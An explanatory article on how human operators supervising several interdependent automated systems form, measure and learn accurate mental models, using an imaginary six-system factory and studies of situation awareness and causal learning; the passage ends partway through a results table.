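# Supervising several automated systems when intervention is rare: how operators form and keep an accurate mental model

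## What does a person do who supervises several automated systems?

In supervisory control, automation runs a process while a person, the operator, sets the goals, monitors what happens and steps in when necessary. The operator may supervise a chemical plant, an airliner, a group of driverless vehicles or the computers behind a website. One operator often supervises several automated systems that depend on one another, and weeks can pass without any of them needing help. When one does, the operator has to know how the systems affect one another and what each is doing at that moment, but gets little practice in either while they run without trouble.

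The term "supervisory control" comes from a comparison with managing people. A supervisor gives general directives, and staff members turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer does the staff's part. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain the comparison in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, their report on a US National Research Council workshop chaired by Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes a control loop. Like a thermostat, it measures the process, compares the reading with a target and corrects the difference, with only general authorization from the operator. In a looser sense, the computer only condenses data for a display or translates a command into detailed steps. An operator may be unable to tell which is happening, because in both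 cases everything he or she sees and does passes through the computer.

Sheridan and Hennessy break the operator's work into a cycle of five steps. The operator plans what the computer should control and when to shut it down, then instructs the computer. While the automation runs, the operator monitors it and makes small corrections to its target values. The operator intervenes by stopping a task, starting another or taking over in an emergency, and then learns from the result to plan better next time. Their simplest example of an intervention is an elevator operator who sees a late passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the door. They count small corrections as monitoring, but when asking how much practice an operator gets, it makes more sense to define an intervention as any act by which the operator changes, stops or takes over what an automated system is doing.

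These steps repeat at different speeds. Operators alternate between monitoring and small corrections within very short intervals. They take longer to go from an intervention to new instructions, and longest to apply lessons from experience to planning. An operator who almost never intervenes therefore spends the day monitoring and making small corrections, rarely returns to planning, and so has little to learn from.

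Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, extends this list with the task of discovering when a system has failed or finished. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short undated statement, lists diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. Both additions matter for an operator who seldom acts, because operators must notice a fault and work out what it is before they can intervene sensibly. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, which describes the automation as a "talented assistant", likewise has the operator estimate the state of the system before deciding whether the assistant needs help.

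The person's share of this work varies by industry. In the nuclear power plants that Sheridan and Hennessy had in mind, electronics triggered the main safeguards in extreme conditions. The operators had to take the follow-up actions, and they had to manage less threatening failures by themselves.

### A factory with six systems

For example, one operator in an imaginary factory supervises six automated systems: a power supply (P), cooling (C), a data network (N), two production lines (A and B) and packaging (K).

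One system depends on another when the other's state affects its own, as the shower depends on the boiler. The arrow P→C means that cooling depends on the power supply. The factory has seven such dependencies: P→C, P→N, C→A, C→B, N→A, A→K and B→K. Both lines need cooling. Line A also takes its settings from the network, while line B keeps its settings in its own controller. Packaging handles what the two lines deliver. The lines and packaging share a separate power feed, so no arrow runs from P to them.

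| System | Depends directly on | Its failure can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply P | none of the other five | C, N, A, B, K |
| Cooling C | P | A, B, K |
| Network N | P | A, K |
| Line A | C, N | K |
| Line B | C | K |
| Packaging K | A, B | none of the other five |

Six systems allow thirty possible arrows, since each system could affect each of the other five. An operator who knows the factory knows that these seven exist and the other twenty-three do not. The absent ones are easy to get wrong. A new operator may well assume that P feeds the lines directly, as a main supply would in many factories, and that belief does no harm until P fails. Line B then keeps running on its own feed until it overheats from lack of cooling, and an operator who thinks it has already stopped will waste the minutes in which it could still shut down properly.

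### Several linked systems that rarely need help

The obvious problem in supervising several systems is limited attention. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the operator of a complex, partly self-running system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once, and might not be able to weigh all the relevant facts even if all of them were displayed. Under current US civil rules for small uncrewed aircraft, one person may not fly more than one at a time without a waiver. *GURU* (2026) treats this as a legal rather than a technical limit, but one that reflects how much attention direct control takes. It contrasts the rule with a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. A supervisor no longer steers but still has to look for signs of trouble, and does this less well, according to *Keeping an Eye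 on AI* (2026), when the signs are hidden, late or scattered across systems.

When systems depend on each other, a fault in one can show up in another. If line A stops, the fault may be in A itself or in the cooling, the network or the power supply. An operator's actions also affect dependent systems, so switching off the cooling for a repair will soon stop both lines. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore count the coupling between subsystems among the things that make a supervisory system complex.

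The operator is the backup for situations that the automation cannot handle. Sheridan and Hennessy describe emergencies as "both rare and unique", so an operator who has dealt with one may not have met anything like the next. People who have only been monitoring also tend to be slower to detect and diagnose faults, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

The operator has a way to cope with any one of these conditions alone, but the other conditions remove it. If the six systems were independent, a fault would stay in one machine, and the operator could deal with that machine and ignore the rest. If they depended on one another but broke down every week, the operator would learn the dependencies from the breakdowns; after the third cooling failure, everyone on the shift would know which lines stop. If there were only one system and it rarely failed, the operator could at least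 give it full attention, and its failures might be few enough to rehearse.

Six linked systems that hardly ever fail offer none of this. As long as P keeps running, the displays look the same whether or not the cooling depends on P. The operator can see the dependency only when P fails, when several systems raise alarms together and there are only minutes to sort them out. Sheridan and Hennessy describe something close to this in layered control systems, where operators largely can't see activity at other levels. That separation can be efficient in normal running, but it makes the state of the whole system very hard to assess when something goes wrong. Their account is the judgement of experienced specialists, and the claim that the combination is worse rests on logic, so neither shows how large the effect is.

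### What the operator has to know

A mental model is the operator's internal representation of how the systems work and affect one another, which the operator uses to explain and predict their behavior. A home cook with a mental model of an oven, for example, can attribute a sunken cake to the open door and expect the next one to rise if the door stays shut. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, define mental models by what they let people do: describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it functions and why it is in its present state, and predict its future states. They warn that if the term covers everything a person knows, researchers will conclude only that people have to know something to do their jobs. They admit that their own definition does not entirely escape this problem, but it does specify particular kinds of knowledge and what each is for.

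Rouse and Morris distinguish how a system operates from what it is doing, and the same distinction applies to the operator's knowledge. Structural knowledge, the lasting part of the mental model, is knowing which systems depend on which, and how. State knowledge, the changing part, is knowing what each system is doing now and will do next. A commuter who knows that the village bus waits for the train has structural knowledge. On hearing that today's train is twenty minutes late, the commuter gains some state knowledge and can work out that the bus will be late too. A person who does not know that the bus waits could not work this out from the delay. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) similarly separates lasting knowledge of the system from what the interface currently shows, and holds that operators need the lasting knowledge to interpret the display.

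Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a driver sees brake lights ahead, understands that a queue is forming and expects to stop before the bend. Situation awareness draws on the mental model, so someone who had never encountered a traffic jam would see the lights but not understand that a queue was forming. It gives the person knowledge of the current state.

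The factory example shows how the two kinds of knowledge work together. Suppose lines A and B have both stopped and packaging has run out of goods. An operator who knows the six systems only individually has three faults to investigate, while one with the right structural knowledge sees that packaging is only waiting for goods, that both lines need cooling, and that a cooling failure would explain everything. An operator who knows to check the network display next can narrow down the cause with one look. If the network is also down, the most likely cause is the power supply, which both cooling and the network depend on. If the network is running normally, the problem is probably in the cooling itself.

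Written procedures cannot replace this sort of inference. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that even an operator with long experience is unlikely to have been explicitly taught the right action for every circumstance. Six systems that can each be only on or off have sixty-four joint states, and real systems have many more than two conditions each. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* concludes that an operator's model of any system of typical size is bound to be incomplete, and that repeated use can fill it with unproven and perhaps wrong beliefs. Systems can also behave in ways their designers never foresaw. Sheridan and Hennessy nevertheless maintain that an operator with an appropriate mental model can handle even a complex system. This strong claim presupposes some way of measuring whether a model is accurate.

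An operator also needs the authority to intervene and enough time to do so before harm results. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists both alongside a usable mental model and sufficient situation awareness. An operator who understands the cooling failure perfectly but needs a manager's signature to stop a production line may be unable to prevent the harm.

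### Watching continuously or waiting for a call

Some operators watch the displays continuously and have to find the signs of trouble themselves. Others do different work until a system alerts them. The factory's operator, for example, might be repairing tools in the workshop when an alarm comes through on the phone. These jobs differ in how much of the monitoring the machines do, and *Humanwashing* (2026) repeats a point from the early literature on automation, that control and monitoring can be automated independently of each other. The common phrase "human on the loop" blurs the difference because it usually means that a person could intervene but does not have to, whether or not that person is watching the system.

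An operator who watches continuously has a better chance of keeping up with the state of the systems, but must stay attentive for hours with almost nothing to see. Even then, the operator has less information than in manual control. *Embodied Supervision* (2024) explains that a person who steers by hand knows which command they have just given and can compare the result with what that command should have produced, whereas a supervisor typically sees only the target and the outcome on a screen.

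An operator who works on request avoids the tedium but arrives with out-of-date state knowledge, and updating it takes time while the fault develops. The arrangement also depends on the system detecting that it needs help. If the network passes outdated settings to line A without detecting an error, no call goes out, and the operator learns of the problem when somebody finds the spoiled goods. When systems depend on each other, the call may also come from a system other than the faulty one. For example, packaging may report that it has nothing to pack when the fault is in the cooling.

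Many jobs, such as control-room work, involve both watching displays and answering alarms. But a finding about people who watched a screen for an hour may not hold for people who leave another task to answer an alarm.

### Where operators do this work

Control room operators supervise power stations, chemical plants and electricity grids, whose parts depend closely on one another and seldom fail seriously. Pilots supervise an autopilot, engine controls and other automatic functions that all act on the same aircraft. In remote vehicle centres, one person supervises several vehicles, sometimes of quite different kinds, as *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes. These vehicles often depend on one another much less than the parts of a plant do. Software operations engineers look after many interdependent computer services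 and often start work on a fault only when they receive an automatic alert.

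## What makes a mental model accurate, and how can that be measured?

An accurate mental model can leave out most of what a system does. The factory's operator does not need to know the temperature in every pipe to know that both lines need cooling. Since the model is bound to be incomplete, *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* requires only that the operator's knowledge be sound and adequate. Knowledge is sound if the facts and inferences the operator relies on are true, and adequate if the operator can always recognize when the system is doing something wrong. An operator who knows only that the lines need cooling has sound but inadequate knowledge, because outdated settings from the network would look like normal operation.

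Whether a mental model is adequate also depends on the displays. The same paper describes a driver whose car has a warning light for low brake fluid. However much the driver knows about brakes, they cannot tell while the light is off whether fluid is slowly leaking or, if the light may be broken, whether enough is left.

### Simplifying without losing the connections

Moray (1990), in *A Lattice Theory Approach to the Structure of Mental Models*, explains mathematically how a mental model can be simpler than a system and still match it. He relates the model to the system by a homomorphism, which the Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Homomorphism* defines as a many-to-one mapping that represents a pattern by a simpler one. A subway map, for example, keeps the connections between stations and drops the bends in the track.

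The factory's operator could group cooling and the network as "services" and the two lines as "production". The seven arrows then shrink to three: power → services → production → packaging. These three arrows still represent every real dependency, and the operator has much less to remember. With this simple model, the operator can correctly predict that a power failure will disturb everything else.

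A simple model that groups systems together keeps the real dependencies but can suggest false ones, because it hides the differences within each group. If the network fails, the model predicts trouble in production, and line A does lose its settings. But line B does not depend on the network, so an operator who expects both lines to stop is wrong.

There is an exact test for whether a simplification fits a system that changes over time. Let s be the real state of the factory, F(s) the state that follows, h(s) the simplified description of a state, and M the rule by which the model moves from one simplified state to the next. The model fits if, for every state s,

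h(F(s)) = M(h(s)).

For a mental model to be accurate, letting the factory run and then simplifying its state must give the same result as simplifying first and then running the model. The grouped model meets this condition if "production is disturbed" means that at least one line is in trouble, but not if it means that both lines have stopped. The same diagram can therefore be accurate for one operator and misleading for another, depending on how each reads the labels.

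Moray arranges the parts of the model in a lattice, ordered by the relation "is caused by". In a lattice, any two elements have a nearest common element below them and another above them. The nearest common cause for lines A and B is the cooling, so an operator who finds both lines stopped looks there first. The trouble may still lie further back, or two faults may have occurred at once.

One system can have several lattices, because people can think about it in terms of purposes, mechanics or physical form. Suppose the cables from the power supply and the separate feed for the lines share a duct, so that a fire there would cut both. An operator who thinks about the physical layout can foresee this common cause, but it does not appear among the seven arrows. Models of one system also differ in detail, from one that shows all six systems, to one that shows only the four groups, to a single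 box labeled "factory". Principia Cybernetica Web notes that such simplifications form a lattice of their own.

Moray derives three sources of error from this account. The operator may connect the parts wrongly, for instance by assuming the power supply feeds the lines directly. The system may change while the model stays the same, as when engineers connect line B to the network and nobody tells the night shift. Or the operator may be unable to reason back from the simple model to the real system. For example, "services are down" could mean that the cooling, the network or both have failed, and the operator can only find out which by checking the displays again.

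### Does a good operator have to have a model?

A well-known argument that operators must have mental models starts from a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). The theorem is about regulators, meaning anything that responds to events in a system to keep the outcomes steady. Conant and Ashby measure steadiness by entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become harder to predict. They proved that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy follows a fixed rule, which assigns one action to each event in the system.

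The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same event with an action that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes with one that leads to outcome 2. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. In an optimal regulator, therefore, all the actions that may follow a given event lead to the same outcome. Keeping any one of these actions for each event and dropping the rest gives the fixed rule.

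Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system and conclude that the brain must model its environment. But such a rule is much less than a mental model. A card that pairs each alarm with a button could satisfy the theorem, even though nobody could use it to explain an alarm or predict the next one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* obscures this difference by requiring that a regulator "be or have" a simplified representation of the system.

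Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators may do equally well without being models, although these are needlessly complex. They note that a slowly changing system needs a model that changes with it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, object that Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only some good regulators, so it does not establish what their title claims. They point to artificial life research, which has produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

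Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from at least some starting states, it keeps itself and its environment within acceptable limits forever, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. An observer can then consistently describe the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals arrive. But the beliefs may be trivial, and another observer may attribute different ones to the same agent.

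Neither theorem shows that a person who rarely intervenes has an accurate model. During normal running the automation does the regulating, so steady output is not evidence of what the operator knows. Low entropy does not even show good regulation in the everyday sense, since a factory that always stands idle has zero entropy. Researchers have to observe operators to find out what they know, and *New Methods for Modeling Human-Machine Interaction*, the abstract of a symposium at which both Moray and Conant spoke, acknowledges that there was little evidence about the structure of people's models or their influence on performance.

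### Asking about the current state

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) mainly tests state knowledge. The researcher freezes a simulation and asks the operator what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The researcher then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation, as *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* explains. In the factory, the questions might be whether the network is running, why line A has slowed down and which system will stop next. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* recommends clear, relevant questions with answers that are plainly right or wrong. Asking them at random moments detects differences between conditions better than asking them at the end.

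Pausing a task to question operators is hard outside a simulator, because real traffic and real plants usually can't be stopped. To write suitable questions, the researcher also has to know in advance what will happen. In the military training exercise described in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, staff answered online questions at two fixed times each day. A questionnaire like that can cover planned events, but it may miss a fact that would have mattered in an unforeseen failure. Researchers can instead question operators while the task continues, but this may distract them.

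*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, found more evidence for SAGAT than for any other kind of measure. SAGAT was more sensitive than questions asked during the task and predicted performance better. But all the supporting evidence came from reviews by Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT, and a critic warned that the way one of those reviews selected significant results could exaggerate how well SAGAT predicts performance. In a separate analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance, so operators can score well on measures of awareness and still perform badly.

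### Scoring a drawing of the dependencies

An operator can answer most questions about current readings without knowing the seven arrows. To test structural knowledge, a researcher can ask the operator to draw the arrows. Suppose the operator draws eight. Five are correct (P→C, C→A, C→B, A→K and B→K) and three are wrong (P→A, P→B and A→B). The operator has missed P→N and N→A.

*A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure* (Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues, 2025) scores such answers with signal detection theory, a method from research on perception. The hit rate is the share of real links that the person reports, here 5/7, or 0.71. The false-alarm rate is the share of absent links that the person reports, here 3/23, or 0.13. Both rates are necessary because someone who drew all thirty possible arrows would have a perfect hit rate.

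The measure d′ ("d-prime") combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Here z(5/7) is about 0.57 and z(3/23) is about −1.12, so the difference between them, d′, is about 1.7. We can picture the operator finding each possible arrow more or less plausible, with real arrows seeming on average 1.7 standard deviations more plausible than absent ones. A d′ of zero would mean that the operator cannot tell real arrows from absent ones. The score is coarse because there are so few real links, and one more correct arrow would raise it to about 2.2.

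The score gives every link the same weight, but missing these two links may do more harm than missing two others. Both connect to the network, which the operator drew with no connections. If the network sends wrong settings to line A, the operator has no reason to check it. If the power fails, the operator sees alarms from the cooling and the network, knows of no common cause and may start two separate investigations. Someone who missed A→K and B→K instead would have the same d′, but those omissions would probably matter less, because no other system depends on packaging and anyone on the factory floor can see where it gets its goods.

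The false links also differ. A power failure does disturb both lines, so P→A and P→B are wrong about the route and the timing but right about where the trouble ends up. A→B predicts an effect that never happens. The operator therefore scores better on which systems each failure can reach, directly or through others:

| | Direct links | Systems that a failure can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Real relations, out of 30 | 7 | 12 |
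| Correctly reported | 5 | 9 |
| Wrongly reported | 3 | 1 |
| Hit rate | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| d′ | 1.7 | 2.3 |

All three relations still missing in the right-hand column involve the network, so the higher score hides the same gap. Both scores also depend on a correct answer key. Sheridan and Hennessy caution that even the designer's model may not fully match the system, and an operator who knows about an undocumented connection would lose points for drawing it.

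### The question affects the answer

Tatlidil and colleagues compared drawings with a more laborious method. One group of participants used an online tool to draw arrows between the parts of everyday objects. Another group answered, for nearly every pair of parts, whether the second would still do its job without the first, such as whether a desk lamp's bulb would still give light without the outlet. Both groups had a labeled diagram and a table of what each part does.

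After exclusions, the first experiment had 195 participants and four kinds of lamp. The second had 233 participants, who each worked on three of ten objects, such as a bicycle or a toilet.

| | Drawing | Removal questions |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: hit rate | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| First experiment: false-alarm rate | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| First experiment: d′ | 1.46 | 2.14 |
| Second experiment: hit rate | 0.29 | 0.54 |
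| Second experiment: false-alarm rate | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Second experiment: d′ | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The removal questions produced more correct links and more false ones, but d′ was better overall. In the second experiment, the advantage in d′ was smaller and statistically significant for only three of the ten objects. The researchers suspect that going through every pair made people consider links they would otherwise have overlooked, but they did not test this.

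They also infer that people may construct a model in response to the question instead of storing a fixed one. The participants were members of the public thinking about household objects, so it is uncertain whether this applies to trained operators. If it does, the model an operator draws during a quiet period may differ from the one they use in an emergency.

Removal questions would also give an operator who knew the factory perfectly two misses and a false alarm. If someone removed line A, packaging would still have line B's goods to pack, so the operator would answer that packaging still works, and the researcher would record no link from line A to packaging. The link from line B would be missed for the same reason. Without cooling, both lines stop and packaging has nothing to do, so the researcher would record a false direct link from cooling to packaging. Asking whether packaging would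 be affected, instead of whether it would still work, avoids the problem.

Even a perfect set of links covers only part of what experienced operators know. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues studied eight panel operators in the petrochemical industry and had expected a mental model to be an understanding of how something works. They widened this definition to include how the system fails and how to work around its problems, according to ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*.

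### Predictions and diagnosis

Operators often cannot put what they know into words, and may not act in line with what they describe. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore suggest asking them what would happen after a particular action and how likely each result is. The factory's operator might give a 90 percent chance that line B will stop within a minute of a power failure. If many such confident predictions turn out wrong, the operator is overconfident and needs better training or information. The US Weather Service had collected its forecasters' probability judgments this way and given them feedback for about fifteen years.

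Operators whose systems rarely fail get few outcomes to learn from, unlike weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained. Most of the testing therefore has to happen in a simulator. A wrong model can also produce a correct prediction. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the power supply feeds the lines directly will still correctly predict that a power failure stops them.

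Diagnosis tests come closest to the real job. The researcher introduces a fault and records whether the operator finds the cause, how long this takes and which displays the operator checks. However, an operator may succeed through luck or a memorized procedure. Sheridan and Hennessy also point out that an operator who chooses the wrong action may have misunderstood the system, overlooked a possible action or misjudged which goal mattered most. More training on the dependencies would help only with the misunderstanding.

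### Knowing the structure but not the state

An experienced operator who returns from the workshop to answer an alarm might be able to draw all seven arrows but not know that the cooling switched to its reserve pump an hour ago. A trainee who has been watching the displays all morning might know about the pump and every other current reading, but not that line B needs cooling.

The experienced operator would score higher on a drawing test, and the trainee would score higher on questions about current readings. If the reserve pump now begins to fail, the trainee notices immediately but thinks line B is safe. The experienced operator doesn't notice, but knows that both lines are at risk once someone mentions the pump. Before then, neither could have said which system would stop next and given the right reason.

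## How does an operator learn which systems depend on which?

A new operator can learn the factory's seven dependencies from a diagram or a colleague, by watching the displays, by switching systems on and off, or by experiencing breakdowns. Each of these can also give the operator a false idea of which system depends on which. Psychologists have mostly compared learning by watching with learning by acting, using small invented systems that the participants had never seen before.

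### Starting from a diagram

Instruction is the fastest way to learn which systems depend on which. Thirty possible dependencies, each present or absent, allow 2³⁰ (about a billion) structures, and a correct diagram shows which one is right. But diagrams often leave out how strong the dependencies are and how long they take to act. The operator may still have to learn from experience whether line B can run without cooling for two minutes or twenty.

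In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) suggest that people usually start with a rough idea of what affects what, for instance that switches affect lights and not the reverse. They then use observation to fill in the details. Waldmann and Hagmayer tested whether people who have a diagram and some records of a system, but have never seen anyone interfere with it, can predict what will happen if somebody does.

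In one experiment, 48 students read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half learned that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan, and the other half learned that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. All the students then studied the same records of 20 animals, in which the three substances usually rose together. Finally, they estimated how many of 20 new animals would have high xanthan, depending on whether someone had only measured the sonin or had deliberately changed it. If pixin causes both substances, high sonin is a sign of high pixin and therefore of high xanthan, unless someone has raised the sonin on purpose.

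| Sonin in the 20 new animals | Pixin causes both: mean answer (correct answer) | Sonin → pixin → xanthan: mean answer (correct answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Found to be high | 14.8 (16) | 13.7 (16) |
| Deliberately raised | 9.0 (10) | 14.0 (16) |
| Found to be normal | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (4) |
| Deliberately lowered | 6.3 (10) | 3.1 (4) |

The students had seen identical records, so the different answers in the second row must have come from the diagrams. The factory's operator needs to make the same distinction. If line A has stopped by itself, the cooling may have failed and line B may stop next, but if the operator has stopped line A for cleaning, line B is in no danger.

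The students did worse when somebody lowered the sonin. The same weakness appeared in an experiment with 50 students and five substances, where the mean answer was 4.8 and the correct answer was 10. Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that participants were unsure what it means to lower a level that is already normal. The weakness may be specific to blood levels, but a similar one would be a problem in a control room, where many emergency actions switch something off.

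These students also had a correct diagram, whereas an operator's may be out of date. Waldmann and Hagmayer cite an earlier proposal that people revise their starting model when it obviously fails to match what they see. A factory that runs smoothly produces hardly any mismatches, so a wrong arrow in the diagram could go uncorrected for years.

### Structures that look the same

Without a diagram, the operator might try to work out the arrows from a log. Leave the network aside for a moment and take only the power supply, the cooling and line A. Suppose that on each of 100 days the operator notes whether each of them was steady or disturbed:

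| Power P | Cooling C | Line A | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady | steady | steady | 80 |
| disturbed | disturbed | disturbed | 5 |
| disturbed | disturbed | steady | 5 |
| steady | disturbed | disturbed | 5 |
| steady | disturbed | steady | 5 |

Line A had trouble on 10 of the 100 days overall, but on 5 of the 10 days with power trouble, so the two are related. The relation disappears if the operator looks only at the 20 days when the cooling was disturbed, because line A then had trouble on half the days whether or not there was power trouble. Statisticians call this conditional independence, meaning that once the operator knows the state of the cooling, also knowing the state of the power supply doesn't help predict trouble on line A.

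The true chain, P→C→A, produces this pattern. So does the reverse chain, A→C→P, and so does P←C→A, in which the cooling disturbs both of the others. Each can also produce the exact numbers. Let Pr(P) be the share of days on which the power was disturbed, and Pr(C|P) the share of those days on which the cooling was disturbed too. The share of days on which all three were disturbed is then:

- for P→C→A: Pr(P) × Pr(C|P) × Pr(A|C) = 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05
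- for A→C→P: Pr(A) × Pr(C|A) × Pr(P|C) = 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05
- for P←C→A: Pr(C) × Pr(P|C) × Pr(A|C) = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

The other rows are equal too, so a longer log of the same kind would not help. Structures that observation cannot tell apart in this way are called "Markov equivalent" (Lagnado and Sloman, 2002, *Learning Causal Structure*). The log does rule out P→C←A, in which the power supply and line A affect the cooling independently, because the power supply and line A would then be unrelated.

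Lagnado and Sloman mention an exception that can help an operator who has seen several breakdowns. Suppose line A can never run without cooling but sometimes stops for other reasons. The log will then contain days when the cooling ran and the line didn't, and no days when the line ran and the cooling didn't. This pattern suggests that the line depends on the cooling, but the operator can see it only after both kinds of breakdown have occurred.

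### Stopping one system alone

Deliberately disturbing the cooling would separate the three structures at once. In research on causes, an intervention sets the state of one thing from outside and thereby cuts it off from its usual causes. A patient who coughs less because of a cough medicine may sleep better, but still has bronchitis. If the operator disturbed the cooling on randomly chosen days, the three structures would predict different amounts of trouble on those days:

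| True structure | Days with power trouble | Days with trouble in line A |
|---|---|---|
| P→C→A | 10%, as usual | 50% |
| A→C→P | 50% | 10%, as usual |
| P←C→A | 50% | 50% |

The same reasoning applies when lines A and B stop together. The cooling may have stopped both, or one line may have stopped the other, and the stopped lines look the same either way. If the operator stops line A alone and line B keeps running, line B does not depend on line A. Stopping line B alone tests whether line A depends on line B.

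Lagnado and Sloman tested how much people gain from acting in this way. They had 33 undergraduates play engineers testing a rocket and chemists making a perfume, watching in one story and acting in the other. In the rocket story, high temperature usually raised the pressure, and high pressure usually launched the rocket. Those who watched this story saw the results of 50 tests, while those who acted ran 50 tests and set either the temperature or the pressure each time. Everyone then chose among five diagrams.

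After watching, the students overwhelmingly chose a diagram in which temperature and pressure affect the launch separately. This did not fit the data, because the pressure was never high when the temperature was low, and none of the five tests with high temperature and low pressure ended in a launch. After acting, the most common choice was the correct chain, in which temperature affects pressure and pressure affects the launch, although the answers as a whole did not differ significantly from guessing. Acting helped more clearly when the students judged whether temperature still matters once the pressure is known. After acting, 19 of the 33 gave answers consistent with the correct view that it does not, compared with 8 after watching.

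Observation alone was more successful in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2003), where participants in three tasks could to some degree use it to tell rival causal structures apart. They improved substantially when they could intervene and see the effects. Waldmann and Hagmayer describe the same results less favorably, as somewhat better with intervention but still far from ideal.

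Acting on a system can also give a false impression of how it behaves on its own. The students who set the pressure to high often saw high pressure together with low temperature, a combination that never occurred unless they caused it. When they later estimated how likely this combination was, their answers matched what they had seen, although the correct value was zero. Lagnado and Sloman point out that the students may have taken the question to be about what they had seen. But an operator who has often run the cooling by hand from a spare generator during power cuts might similarly come to believe that cooling does not need the power supply.

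### When watching works as well as acting

A person who acts on a system chooses what to test and knows when to look for an effect. Lagnado and Sloman (2004), in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, separated these two benefits in four experiments with a causal chain. People who intervened chose the correct structure more often than people who only watched. The second and third experiments ruled out better information as the explanation, and the fourth supported the idea that people take whatever changes right after their action to be its effect.

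If the main benefit of intervening is knowing when to watch for changes, observers should be able to share it. When a colleague announces over the radio that she is stopping line A, everyone in the control room knows when to watch. The observers in *Learning Causal Structure* had less information. They could tell that the launch came last, because they had to click a button to find out whether it happened, but they were not shown whether the temperature or the pressure had changed first.

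An experiment with children supports the idea that people can learn causal structure without intervening themselves. *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016) reports that children from the age of six or seven could use their own interventions to identify a causal chain, and that those who chose more informative interventions drew more correct conclusions. In a second experiment, children who did not choose and carry out the interventions themselves did just as well, but the quality of the interventions no longer predicted how well they did, so they may have learned in a different way. Children using a simple device are very different from operators in a plant, so the result may not apply fully to operators.

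People can also intervene in a system without learning much about it. In *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink rewarded participants for working out the structure of uncertain systems through interventions they chose freely. Adults can do this well with a handful of variables, according to a research review in *Active causal structure learning in continuous time* (Gong, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2023). But they often test the explanation they already favor when another test would distinguish between more possibilities, and they can learn less from a badly chosen intervention than from passive observation.

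Operators rarely act in order to learn. They switch to the reserve pump to get the lines running again, and after a few successes they know that the switch works. They can know this without knowing which systems depend on which. Hagmayer, Meder and colleagues (2010), in *Spontaneous causal learning while controlling a dynamic system*, designed two experiments to distinguish these two kinds of knowledge. Participants first learned to control one outcome in a changing system. The researchers then altered the system's causal structure and checked whether participants took the change into account. Someone who has learned only which action brings which result has no basis for predicting the effects of such a change.

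In the factory, engineers might give line B its own cooling unit. The next time line B overheats, an operator who has learned only that the reserve pump restarts both lines will turn on the pump, while one who knows why the pump used to work will check the new unit. Before the change, both operators would have handled every stoppage equally well.

### Which came first?

Real systems reveal their states over time, whereas the rows of a log present them all at once. If the power fails, then the cooling, and then line A, that order is evidence against A→C→P. Adults readily use such clues. McCormack and Burns, in *Temporal information and children's and adults' causal inferences*, showed people a first event followed by two others, which happened either together or one after the other. Adults inferred different causal structures in the two cases and made different predictions about interventions.

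Knowing how long an effect should take also helps an operator identify dependencies. Gong and colleagues describe an experiment in which a ball rolled through an apparatus towards a light switch. People who knew the ball needed time to reach the switch were more willing to conclude that it had turned on the light when the light came on after a few seconds than when it came on instantly. Similarly, an operator who knows that a line takes several minutes to overheat can rule out lost cooling as the cause if the line stops the moment the pump fails.

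The order in which faults appear can mislead an operator about which system depends on which. Displays may update at different intervals, so a stopped production line may appear before the cooling failure that caused it. Two effects of a common cause also seldom occur at exactly the same time, so the earlier one looks like the cause of the later one.

Gong and colleagues studied how people learn structure as events unfold. In their first experiment, 74 people explored devices on a screen, each made of three or four circles with hidden links. Clicking a circle activated it, and any circle it was linked to usually lit up about a second and a half later. Participants had 45 seconds and at most six clicks for each device, and earned more if they marked the right links early. Some devices contained loops, so activating a circle could eventually cause it to activate again. The factory would have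 such a loop if a full packaging belt slowed the lines.

| | Devices without loops | Devices with loops |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of circles judged correctly (guessing: 25%) | 67% | 51% |
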